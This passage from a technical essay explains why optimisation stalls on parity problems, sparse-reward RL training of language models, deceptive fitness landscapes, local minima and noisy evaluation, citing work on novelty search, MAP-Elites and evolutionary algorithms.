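where E is the average over all strings. The target appears only in the second term, which measures how strongly the labels correlate with the network's sensitivity to its weights.

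Different parities are uncorrelated, so geometrically they point in perpendicular directions. An arrow of fixed length can't lean far towards each of 2ᵈ perpendicular directions, because by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of its components add up to its squared length. If G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of ∂p/∂w, the squared correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most G², and their average is at most G²/2ᵈ. This gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove, also for some other losses:

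Var(∇F) ≤ G²/2ᵈ

The variance is taken across possible targets, so it measures how much the gradient depends on which parity is the target. The bound holds for every architecture, and the network's depth and width affect it only through G.

For 30 bits, there are 2³⁰ strings, or about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/32,768 in size. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, and the sampling error can be about G/√B. With a thousand examples, that error can be about a thousand times larger than the part that depends on the target. Reducing it to the same size would take about a billion examples per step, as many as there are strings.

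Rounding matters less at this size. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can still register one part in 32,768, and the signal falls below the rounding error only at around 50 bits. The coarser 16-bit formats common in training large networks would already lose the signal at 30 bits.

The examples contain plenty of information about the secret subset, because each one gives an equation. Let vᵢ stand for 1 if bit i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and count 1 + 1 as 0. With three bits, the string 110 with the label "odd" means v₁ + v₂ = 1. If 011 is also odd and 111 is even, then v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, and the subset consists of bits 1 and 3. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset more than 99.9% of the time, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for such equations, finds it in fewer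 than 40,000 elementary operations. Gradient descent fails on the same data because it uses averages over many examples, which contain almost no information about a parity.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of linear algebra, because Gaussian elimination needs perfect labels. Barak and colleagues note that if even a tiny share of the labels is wrong, researchers believe every method needs a number of steps that grows roughly like nᵏ to find a parity of k bits among n.

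The variance bound is also an average over targets, so it leaves open whether some particular parity is easy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory, can learn the parity of all the bits. It needs to store only whether the number of ones so far is odd. But Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with small perturbations, learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a minimum size, including the parity of all the bits.

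### Sparse parities and intermediate labels

The 2ᵈ in the bound is the number of possible targets, so having fewer targets allows a larger signal. If the secret subset contains three of 30 bits, there are 4,060 possible targets, and the bound allows a signal of about G/64.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on such sparse parities, with two to four secret bits among 10, 20 or 30. The networks included small transformers, the architecture behind language models. With the best of four learning rates, nearly all of the networks reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random trials, though a few needed larger batches. The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. This is close to the theoretical minimum for any method that learns from noisy averages.

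In most runs accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then shot up. Barak and colleagues found that training was slowly strengthening the weights on the secret bits all along. Blind search could also produce a sudden jump, but it would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did.

Their simplest illustration is a single unit whose weights all start at 1. The slope for a secret bit depends on the correlation between the majority value of all the bits and the parity of the other k − 1 secret bits. For an irrelevant bit, it depends on the correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits, which is weaker. The gap between the two slopes shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the total number of bits, so detecting it takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples. For four secret bits among about thirty, that is about 27,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. There can therefore be a slope that a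 network can use even when its accuracy curve is flat. However, training time grew more steeply on larger problems, and making the networks wider stopped helping beyond a certain size.

Another remedy is to supervise the intermediate steps. In a second experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network one or more small images at a time, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and trained it to determine whether the number of downward lines was odd. One part of the network rated each image and another combined the ratings. When they trained it only on the final answer, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the slope of each line, it quickly learned the longer versions in runs of 2,500 steps.

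The extra labels gave the first part of the network its own score to climb. Without them, that part's training signal had to pass through the parity computation, and with three images the noise almost hid it. Giving a part its own score is the remedy Newell and Minsky proposed for credit assignment, and it requires someone who knows the subgoals and can label them.

Sometimes the score contains useful local information that the gradient doesn't capture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also studied a model that rounds its output down to one of a fixed set of levels. This step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so it gives backpropagation no information about how to improve. Replacing it with a smooth approximation made training slow or unsuccessful, but an update rule that did not use the gradient solved the problem efficiently from local information.

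### When every sampled answer fails

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on a verifier's marks, runs into the same difficulty. If the model never solves a problem, its score there is as flat as the lock's. All the answers in each GRPO group get the same mark, so the model learns nothing from them. *ExTra* (2026) points out that only a separate penalty for drifting from the original model, if the trainer uses one, can still move the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all.

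If the chance of success is very low but not zero, enough attempts will eventually produce a success. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that all K attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)ᴷ. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) puts this at 18.5% when p is 0.1 and 2.8% when p is 0.2. When p is 0.001, it is 98.4%. When p is one in a million, the first success takes 62,500 groups on average.

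A failed group is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot solve a problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. It will still fail all eight attempts in a group about two-thirds of the time.

Failed groups are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard maths training set, and it failed all 32 attempts on more than half of them. Larger models can solve more of these problems, but there are presumably still problems they can't solve.

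A language model has one advantage over someone trying the lock, because it uses the same weights for every problem. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains that under standard GRPO, unsolved problems become solvable only through this sharing, as the model learns from nearby problems of intermediate difficulty. Trainers can encourage this with a curriculum, a selection of tasks that includes easier ones.

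Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, compared curricula against partial credit on an artificial task. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model received a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and had to give the path from the centre to a named tip. It never succeeded, and training with Dr. GRPO left its success rate at zero.

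Three methods designed for rare rewards failed too. One of them, VinePPO, has the model finish its answer several times from just before a reasoning step and several times from just after, and credits the step with the change in the success rate. But if all of these attempts fail, both rates are zero and so is the credit. A second method uses a different model to finish the answers. With helpers that could solve 65% or 85% of the graphs, at least half of the steps received some credit, but the trained model still failed and often ended up repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers' approach was too different from the model's own. The third method, which rewards at least one success among several attempts, also failed.

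Adding easier graphs to the training data solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. When half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned the large graphs as well. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to try two branches and then answer. Graphs with five branches of two nodes didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. Mixing all the sizes worked, so the trainer didn't have to know in advance which ones would help. But the experiment used one small model on one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result carries over to mathematics or programming.

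Qu and colleagues got the opposite result in mathematics. They mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Success on the hard problems rose faster at first than when the model trained on them alone, but levelled off lower. They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of a learner to keep improving where it already earns rewards at the expense of everything else. In a smaller test with one hard and one easy problem, the easy problem slowed learning on the hard one substantially when their subjects were unrelated, and did less harm when they were closely related. This may explain why the two studies differ, since a five-branch graph requires the same search procedure as a ten-branch graph, while an easy maths problem may have little in common with a hard one.

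Encouraging the model to vary its output didn't help either. When Qu and colleagues added a bonus for less predictable wording, the text became increasingly random, but the number of solvable problems stayed about the same. They had more success with hints. For each hard problem, they took a human-written solution and looked for the shortest opening portion that let the model finish correctly at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. The model learned only from its own continuations, not by copying the human text, yet it solved 10% more of the hard problems when given no hints. On competition benchmarks, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 48% before training to as much as 58%.

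It is easier to show that hints bring back rewards than to show that the model can later solve problems without them. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), adding worked solutions to the prompt raised the average reward on hard problems from 0.091 to 0.790. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a model that had failed every attempt at 98 problems solved 78 of them at least once after seeing a simpler subproblem for each. Both figures measure performance with the help available. When Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from the hint without restating any of it, it did better on problems with hints but worse on the same problems without them.

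Partial credit can still work if it doesn't depend on eventual success. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) ranks the wrong answers in a group and gives them graded advantages, so even a group of failures can change the weights. Models trained this way first solved hard problems sooner and were more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts. But on those problems the model climbs the ranking instead of the verifier's score, and the best-ranked failure isn't necessarily the closest to a solution.

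## What happens when a better score leads away from the solution?

A graded score gives the learner a slope to follow, but the slope may not lead to the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when the fingers are pulled apart. Loosening it requires pushing the fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. A hill-climber that scored each move by how far apart the fingers were would reject every push.

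### Local peaks and ridges

A candidate is a local peak if no small change improves its score, so local peaks depend on both the score and the changes the learner can make. Suppose the dial on the two-knob box shows a + b − 3|a − b|, and each knob goes from 1 to 10. At a = 4, b = 4, the dial reads 8. Turning either knob up one notch lowers the reading to 6, and turning either down one notch lowers it to 4, so someone who turns one knob at a time stops there. But turning both knobs up one notch together raises the reading to 10, and repeating that move leads to 20, the highest possible reading.

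The settings with a = b form a ridge, a narrow strip of high ground that runs diagonally to the available moves. Every point on it is a local peak for a climber that turns one knob at a time. Gradient ascent turns both knobs at once, so it can follow a ridge with smooth sides if its steps are small enough not to overshoot. The remedy for a ridge is to add a move that runs along it. A peak with low ground all around it is harder to leave, and the usual remedy is to restart from random points and keep the best result. That works well only if a reasonable share of starting points lead to the highest peak.

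### A score that points the wrong way

A score is deceptive if its small improvements point away from the best candidate. Trap functions are deceptive by design. In a simple one, a string of five ones scores 5, and any other five-bit string scores 4 minus its number of ones:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Steepest ascent tests all five single-bit flips and makes the one that raises the score most. From 11100, adding a one lowers the score from 1 to 0, and removing a one raises it to 2. The climber therefore removes the remaining ones and stops at 00000, with a score of 4. From 11110, the flip to 11111 gains 5 points and every other flip gains 1, so the climber reaches 11111. Steepest ascent succeeds only from 11111 itself and the five strings with four ones, which are 6 of the 32 possible starts. A climber that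 tests flips in random order and takes the first improvement moves from a string with four ones to 11111 only one time in five, so its chance of success from a random start is 2 in 32.

A few restarts will solve a single block. But if a fifty-bit string consists of ten such blocks and its score is their sum, the climber needs a lucky start in all ten at once, which has a probability of (6/32)¹⁰, or about 5 in 100 million. The problem isn't visible in the score, which typically rises from an average of about 17 out of 50 for a random string to about 42 when the climber finishes, while the number of ones falls from an average of 25 to about nine.

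One long trap is even worse, which supports Minsky's warning that hill-climbing can do more harm than good. Suppose a string of twenty ones scores 20 and any other twenty-bit string scores 19 minus its number of ones. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible starts lead to the top, and each climb takes about 220 readings. A climber that restarts after every failure therefore needs about 11 million readings on average, compared with about a million for picking strings at random.

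### Building blocks and the Royal Road

John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, thought that recombination gave them an advantage over hill-climbing. According to his building-block hypothesis, a genetic algorithm works well when short patterns that raise the score can combine into longer patterns that raise it further. In the fifty-bit problem, a block of 11111 is such a pattern. Among 500 random strings, about 16 have 11111 in any given block, so the population almost certainly contains every piece of the solution. Recombination can bring the finished blocks of two strings together in one step, so no string has to pass through the low scores in between.

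This helps only with blocks that are already finished, because selection favours the wrong smaller pieces. Five-bit strings that begin with 0 score 2 on average, while those that begin with 1 score 1.375. Strings that begin with 0000 average 3.5, and those that begin with 1111 average 2.5. This fits David Goldberg's original 1987 definition of deception, as summarised by Lehman and Stanley, in which a problem is deceptive if its small building blocks do not combine into the best solution.

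Researchers have disagreed about how much deception matters. Some thought the field overemphasised it, but Darrell Whitley concluded in 1991 that every challenging problem contains some deception. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm does not solve it in a reasonable time. That definition is too broad to explain why an algorithm fails, since it also covers the lock with one working setting, where the score gives no guidance towards the solution.

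Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, tested the building-block hypothesis on a function with no deception. They called it a Royal Road because they expected it to lead a genetic algorithm straight to the best string. It divides 64 bits into eight blocks of eight and awards 8 points for each block that is all ones and nothing for a partly correct one. They expected recombination to combine finished blocks, and hill-climbers to do badly because the score doesn't change until all eight bits in a block are right.

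Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm took an average of 61,334 evaluations to find the best string. As expected, two hill-climbers that accepted only improvements never found it within 256,000 evaluations. A third, random-mutation hill-climbing, flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. It took only 6,179 evaluations, about a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm.

Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, explain that the third climber can explore plateaus because it accepts equal scores. It wanders among unfinished versions of a block until it happens on eight ones, and it rejects any later flip that would break the block. With a single block, this takes 301 flips on average, slightly more than the 256 possible settings. With eight blocks, the first also takes about 301, since any of the eight will do. After that, an eighth of the flips hit the finished block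 and are wasted, so the next block takes 8/7 as long. The waste grows until the last block takes eight times as long as the first. The total is

301.2 × (8/8 + 8/7 + 8/6 + … + 8/1) ≈ 6,549

which is close to the measured average.

Mitchell and colleagues blamed the genetic algorithm's slowness at least partly on hitchhiking. When one string completes a block, its score jumps and its descendants spread quickly through the population. They inherit its other bits too, including zeros that selection has never tested. Soon most strings have the same zeros, especially close to the completed block, where recombination seldom separates them from it. The population then lacks the variety that recombination needs to find the remaining blocks.

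To see how fast recombination could be, they analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that knows which blocks to look for. It draws a fresh random string each time and copies any new finished block into a saved string. Their formula gives about 700 evaluations for the same problem. This is a lower limit, because no real algorithm knows the blocks in advance. The figure still shows how much hitchhiking slowed the real algorithm, since every draw in the idealised version is an independent trial for all eight blocks at once.

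They then designed a 128-bit problem in which the score rose only slightly at each new level, so that no string could take over the population quickly. The first level required one finished block, the second a matching pair, the third a group of four and the fourth a group of eight. The genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than the climber, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues called these results preliminary, and Mitchell and Forrest concluded that the building-block hypothesis alone can't predict when a genetic algorithm will outperform a hill climber.

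The climber's success doesn't extend to traps. Accepting ties was enough on the first Royal Road function because it has plateaus but no false peaks. On the five-bit trap, the same climber would stay at 00000, since flipping any one bit lowers the score.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley tried to avoid deception by taking the goal out of the score. In their main experiment, a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze. A small neural network steered it, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds units and connections.

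In one version, the score was how close the robot finished to the goal. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, and the robot had to move well away from the goal to get round them. In the other version, called novelty search, the score was how different the robot's finishing point was from earlier ones. For a finishing point x, it was

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their time. The goal played no part in this score. The program checked separately whether a robot had reached it, so that it knew when to stop.

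Each version had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 runs, taking about 35,000 evaluations on average when it succeeded. The version that scored closeness to the goal solved it in three runs, or four according to a later passage of the paper. NEAT with random selection solved it in four. Selecting for closeness to the goal was therefore no better than selecting at random. On an easier maze, novelty search and the closeness version both succeeded every time, but novelty search was three times faster.

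Rewarding novelty helped because once robots had finished at all the easy places, they could only finish somewhere new by getting past more walls. Another test used the original closeness score but rewarded unusual values instead of high ones. This solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, which was better than rewarding high scores but much worse than rewarding new finishing points. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the score alone can't distinguish which of them is on the right route.

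Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search did better in a second task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. Novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, while search guided by distance averaged 2.88 metres. More than 40% of the distance-guided runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, probably because falling far forwards scores better than the first clumsy attempts at stepping.

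The designer still has to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished because the task was to reach a place, so novelty search had useful guidance even though it didn't use the goal's location. When they removed two outer walls, robots could count as novel by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Scoring robots by their closeness to the goal solved it in 2, which is not a significant difference.

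Cuccu and Gomez raised the same objection using a task with a much larger space of possible solutions, where selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for the ordinary score. Lehman and Stanley's own tests suggest that the number of possible behaviours is only part of the problem. When they described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of only the last one, novelty search did about as well as before. The enclosed maze still limited what a robot could do. Novelty search struggles when there are endless new behaviours that have nothing to do with the task. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) likewise warns that in a large space novelty search can search mostly in regions that never lead to a promising solution.

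### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods bring back the score but use it only to compare candidates that behave similarly. The most popular, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best-scoring candidate found so far in each. It picks a stored candidate at random, changes it slightly, and works out which cell the result belongs in. The new candidate is kept if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there. A low-scoring candidate can therefore survive as a stepping stone as long as nothing better has been found in its cell.

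Suppose the archive for the twenty-bit trap has one cell for each number of ones. A string with twelve ones then doesn't compete with the higher-scoring string that has eleven, so the search can keep adding ones until it reaches all twenty. If every change flips one random bit, this takes at most about 1,500 readings on average, compared with a million for random guessing. Counting ones works this well only because the best string is all ones. If it were an arbitrary mixture of zeros and ones, the same cells wouldn't help find it. Choosing the cells is another way of supplying what Minsky called a heuristic connection.

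Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, prove that this kind of archive can help on more realistic problems. They compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that differs only in making each new candidate compete against the worst in the whole population. One problem is to choose at most k items to maximize their combined value, when each item adds less value to a larger collection. MAP-Elites keeps the best collection of each size, so it can add a fourth item to a good collection of three even if larger collections already score higher. It reaches at least 63% of the best possible value in average time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. On some instances, the other algorithm needs exponential time to get much above half the best possible value.

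Using an archive still requires judgement. Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, report that the standard measure of an archive, the sum of the scores in its cells, poorly predicts which settings will solve a deceptive maze. Some researchers are trying to reduce how much the designer must decide. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) automatically learns the features that define the cells. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) instead gives the search several objectives based on different heuristics, which may keep the population varied without an explicit measure of diversity. When the search reaches a false peak on one objective, it may still be able to improve on another. But Lehman and Stanley point out that splitting a problem into several objectives can also make it harder.

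### Does backpropagation get stuck?

In the epilogue they added to *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert complained that many supporters of neural networks misunderstood backpropagation. They saw it as only an efficient way to compute a gradient, one that did not overcome the basic limitations of hill-climbing. Minsky repeated the complaint in a later online comment, giving the example of getting stuck on local peaks.

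They were right about what backpropagation does, but whether false peaks stop it depends on the shape of the loss. A false peak in the score corresponds to a false valley in the loss, a point where every small change to the weights raises the loss even though a lower loss exists elsewhere.

In a network with many weights, most points where the slope is zero are saddle points rather than false valleys. At a saddle point, the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and should return the input unchanged. Its loss is (ab − 1)². At a = b = 0, the slope is zero and the loss is 1. Raising one weight slightly and lowering the other increases the loss, but raising both slightly reduces it.

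A saddle point delays a learner but rarely traps it. With a step size of 0.1, two equal weights near zero grow by about 20% per step. They reach 0.5 in a little over 20 steps if they start from 0.01, and in a little over 70 if they start from one millionth. Only an exact balance, such as a = −b, leads the learner into the saddle point, and the randomness in ordinary training would soon break it.

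For a level point to be a false valley, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a level point with twenty directions would have about one chance in a million of being a false valley. Real directions aren't independent, so this is only an intuition, but there is evidence for a similar pattern. Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization*, looked for level points in small networks trained on reduced images. The higher the loss at such a point, the larger the share of directions that curved downwards, so points with a high loss tended to have directions in which the loss could still fall.

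A stronger argument applies to overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their training examples. Let pᵢ be the network's output on example i and eᵢ its error there. The slope of the squared loss ½Σeᵢ² is

∇L = Σ eᵢ∇pᵢ

If no ∇pᵢ is a combination of the others, the sum can be zero only if every error is zero, so the learner can't stop at a false valley. Such independence requires at least as many weights as examples. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that in sufficiently wide networks it lasts throughout training, and gradient descent brings the training loss to zero. The proof requires networks far wider than those people use.

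Gradient descent works well on networks of ordinary size too. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) reports that standard image networks learned every label in a set of 50,000 small photographs, even when the labels were random. The networks had to memorise each label because there was no pattern to find, yet gradient descent didn't get stuck. But such a network can only guess at the labels of new photographs, so minimising the training loss doesn't ensure that it has learned anything useful.

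Smaller networks do get stuck. In *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2018) studied a simple case in which a network learns to imitate another network of the same size. They showed that false valleys exist with 6 to 20 hidden units, and in their experiments gradient descent often ended in one. Adding a few more hidden units than the task required made this much rarer.

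The proof for wide networks does not directly cover today's language models, which usually train on more tokens than they have weights. The evidence for large networks is therefore mainly that training works and that separate runs give similar results. For instance, D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image recognisers had nearly equal test accuracy, which would be surprising if false peaks of very different heights were common. The claim that false peaks generally defeat backpropagation has proved wrong for large networks that learn from labelled examples. Minsky's 1961 view, that false peaks are a lesser problem than finding any significant peak at all, has held up better.

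The charge has more force when a learner has to produce the candidates that it learns from. Suppose a policy writes five-bit strings by choosing each bit independently, with probability p of a one, and receives the trap score as its reward. Its average reward is

4 − 5p + 6p⁵

The slope, −5 + 30p⁴, is negative until p reaches about 0.64. A policy that starts at p = 0.5 therefore learns to write zeros, even if it computes the slope exactly.

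A more flexible policy can avoid this false peak. If each of the 32 strings has its own adjustable weight, the exact gradient always raises the weight of 11111, because that string's reward is always above the policy's average. But the size of the increase is proportional to how often the policy produces 11111. On the twenty-bit trap, a policy that starts by choosing at random produces the best string about once in a million attempts. In practice, training uses only the strings that are sampled, so if the best one isn't sampled early, it becomes even rarer as the policy shifts toward strings with many zeros.

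## How does random noise mislead genetic algorithms and other selective search?

In the traps and mazes, a candidate got the same score every time. But many real scores vary between measurements, for example a backgammon program's win rate over a few games or a language model's score on a random batch of problems. This random error, or noise, is especially dangerous for selective search, which keeps some candidates and discards the rest. Genetic algorithms work this way, so they can discard a good candidate because of one unlucky measurement.

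### One comparison between two candidates

Suppose candidate A is truly better than candidate B by δ, and each measurement adds an independent error drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The difference between the two readings then has mean δ and standard deviation σ√2, so the chance that B gets the higher reading is

P(wrong) = Φ(−δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the search picks the worse candidate 47% of the time, which is nearly as bad as tossing a coin.

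Averaging n measurements of each candidate divides the standard deviation by √n. For 95% reliability, δ must equal 1.645 of these smaller standard deviations, which gives

n = 2 × 1.645² × (σ/δ)²

In the example, each candidate needs about 541 measurements, so a single comparison takes 1,082. Halving δ quadruples both figures. Noise is therefore a bigger problem near a smooth peak, where the hill flattens and δ shrinks. On the two-knob box, the first successful turn raised the dial by 5 and the last by 1. With the same noise, a reliable comparison would take 25 times as many readings for the last turn as for the first.

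### Why the winner looks better than it is

A second problem is that a search usually picks the highest score from many candidates, and that score tends to be too high. Suppose a hundred candidates all have a true score of 0.50, and σ is again 0.1. The highest of a hundred readings is on average about 2.5σ above the mean, so the winner appears to score about 0.75. If the search measures the winner again, it will score 0.50 on average. Each reading is unbiased, but choosing the highest one selects the largest positive error. With a thousand candidates, the winner's score is on average about 3.2σ too high.

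If the candidates' true scores differ, the winner tends to be better than average, but by less than it seems. Suppose the true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The readings then have a variance of 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125, and only a fifth comes from real differences. The highest of a hundred readings is on average 0.28 above the mean, and a fifth of that, 0.056, is real. The candidate with the highest true score is on average 0.125 above the mean.

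The overestimate does lasting harm if the search stores it. Suppose the winner has a true score of 0.50 but keeps its reading of 0.75. A new candidate with a true score of 0.51 can replace it only if its own measurement error is at least +0.24, which happens about once in 120 measurements. The search can avoid this by measuring the old candidate again at every comparison, but this takes twice as many measurements, and an unlucky new reading may let a worse candidate replace a good one.

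### Many rough scores or a few exact ones

The figure of 541 seems to suggest that a genetic algorithm should measure every candidate with great care. Grefenstette (1985), in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, reported experiments with Michael Fitzpatrick that pointed the other way. In the first, a genetic algorithm had to minimise x² + y² + z² from readings with artificial noise. They counted how many evaluations it took to bring the true value below 0.05, and the number rose almost in a straight line with the noise:

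E ≈ 1,244 + 2,268σ

Averaging n samples per evaluation reduces the noise from σ to σ/√n, but each evaluation then takes n times as many samples. If σ = 1, the formula gives 3,512 evaluations with one sample each, or 1,471 evaluations with a hundred samples each, which use about 147,000 samples in total. One sample per candidate is best at any noise level if producing a new candidate takes almost no work. If producing one takes as much work as a hundred samples, about 18 samples per candidate is best for σ = 1.

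In their second experiment, Grefenstette and Fitzpatrick used a genetic algorithm to align two X-ray images of a neck, taken before and after an injection of dye. The exact score was the average difference between the images over 10,000 pixels, but the algorithm could estimate it from a random sample of them. With a limit of about 200,000 pixel comparisons, it did best with about ten pixels per candidate. The same limit would have allowed only 20 exact scores, too few for even the first generation of 80 candidates. One pixel per candidate was too few, and they expected the best number to depend heavily on the application.

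A genetic algorithm can use such rough scores because its candidates share parts. Suppose a string has a hundred bits, each correct bit adds 0.01 to the score, and σ is 0.1. Testing the bits one at a time would take 1,082 measurements per bit, or about 108,000 in total. But in a random population, about half the strings have any given bit right. Comparing their average score with that of the other strings estimates the bit's value, and the same measurements can be used for all hundred bits. Variation in the other bits raises the number needed to about 1,350 strings, each measured once. Minsky's jittering units save effort in the same way. A genetic algorithm never calculates these averages, but strings with the better version of a bit have slightly more offspring, which has a similar effect over many strings.

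### How much noise can the simplest evolutionary algorithm tolerate?

Most of the mathematics concerns the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has a population of one. At each step, it copies the current string, flips each of the copy's n bits with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with this offspring if the offspring scores at least as high. Researchers usually test it on two problems. OneMax counts the ones in the string, while LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero, so 1110111 scores 3. Under one-bit noise, the standard noise model, each evaluation has probability p of returning the score of a copy with one random bit flipped instead of the string's true score.

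The first rigorous result came from Stefan Droste in 2004. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2017) describes how he studied OneMax with an algorithm that measures the parent again at every comparison. The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, as long as p is at most of the order of (log n)/n. With more noise than that, it grows faster than any power of n.

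A simplified climber shows where this threshold comes from. Suppose it flips one random bit per step, and every comparison is wrong with probability w. If k of the n bits are zeros, a share k/n of the flips are improvements, and the climber accepts them with probability 1 − w. The rest do damage, and it accepts them with probability w. Its average progress per step is

(k/n)(1 − w) − (1 − k/n)w = k/n − w

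Progress therefore stops once the share of zeros falls to w. If one comparison in ten is wrong, a climber with a hundred bits fluctuates around ten zeros, because by then most flips are harmful and wrongly accepting even a small share of them cancels the gains.

In the long run, each bit is zero with probability w, independently of the others, so the climber's string is all ones a fraction (1 − w)ⁿ of the time. For a hundred bits, this is 37% of the time if w is 1%, but only about one step in 38,000 if w is 10%. Since (1 − w)ⁿ is roughly e^(−wn), the wait for the best string stays polynomial only if wn grows no faster than log n, which matches Droste's threshold.

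Noise can do more damage on LeadingOnes than on OneMax, where a typical mistake sets the search back by one bit. Suppose a hundred-bit parent has 90 leading ones, and noise flips its tenth bit when the algorithm measures it again. The parent now scores 9, so an offspring that has lost any of the later ones can replace it, and this single mistake can undo most of the progress.

Sudholt (2018) proved in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* that the expected time on LeadingOnes is n² multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with pn², for noise rates p up to about 1/n. The climb takes about n² steps even without noise, so it finishes in polynomial time only if serious mistakes are very rare over that many steps. This lowers the tolerable noise rate to about (log n)/n². In Sudholt's experiments with 100 bits, the running time rose sharply at a noise rate of about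 0.4%, and at 1.6% nearly every run reached the limit of 100,000 generations.

Producing several offspring in each generation and comparing only the best of them with the parent can protect against noise. With sixteen offspring, Sudholt's algorithm still worked when noise affected half of all readings. About 37% of offspring are exact copies of the parent, so in about 96% of generations at least one of the sixteen is a copy with a correct reading. That copy can preserve the parent's progress even if the parent gets a low reading.

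Another defence is to demand a margin. In *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013) studied an algorithm for OneMax that accepts an offspring only if it beats the parent by at least one point. The algorithm then accepts a string with one fewer 1 only if it reads both the offspring too high and the parent too low. They proved that it tolerates noise in at least 18% of readings at any string length, whereas Droste's threshold shrinks towards zero as strings get longer. Pollack and Blair similarly required backgammon challengers to win more than a bare majority of games.

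### When averaging more readings makes things worse

Qian and colleagues also proved that averaging enough readings makes OneMax and LeadingOnes solvable in polynomial time at any level of one-bit noise. But more readings are not always better. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) studied LeadingOnes with p = 1, where noise flips one random bit at every reading. With a single reading per string, the search takes exponential time. Averaging about 4n⁴ log n/15 readings reduces this to polynomial time, but averaging n⁵ or more makes it exponential again.

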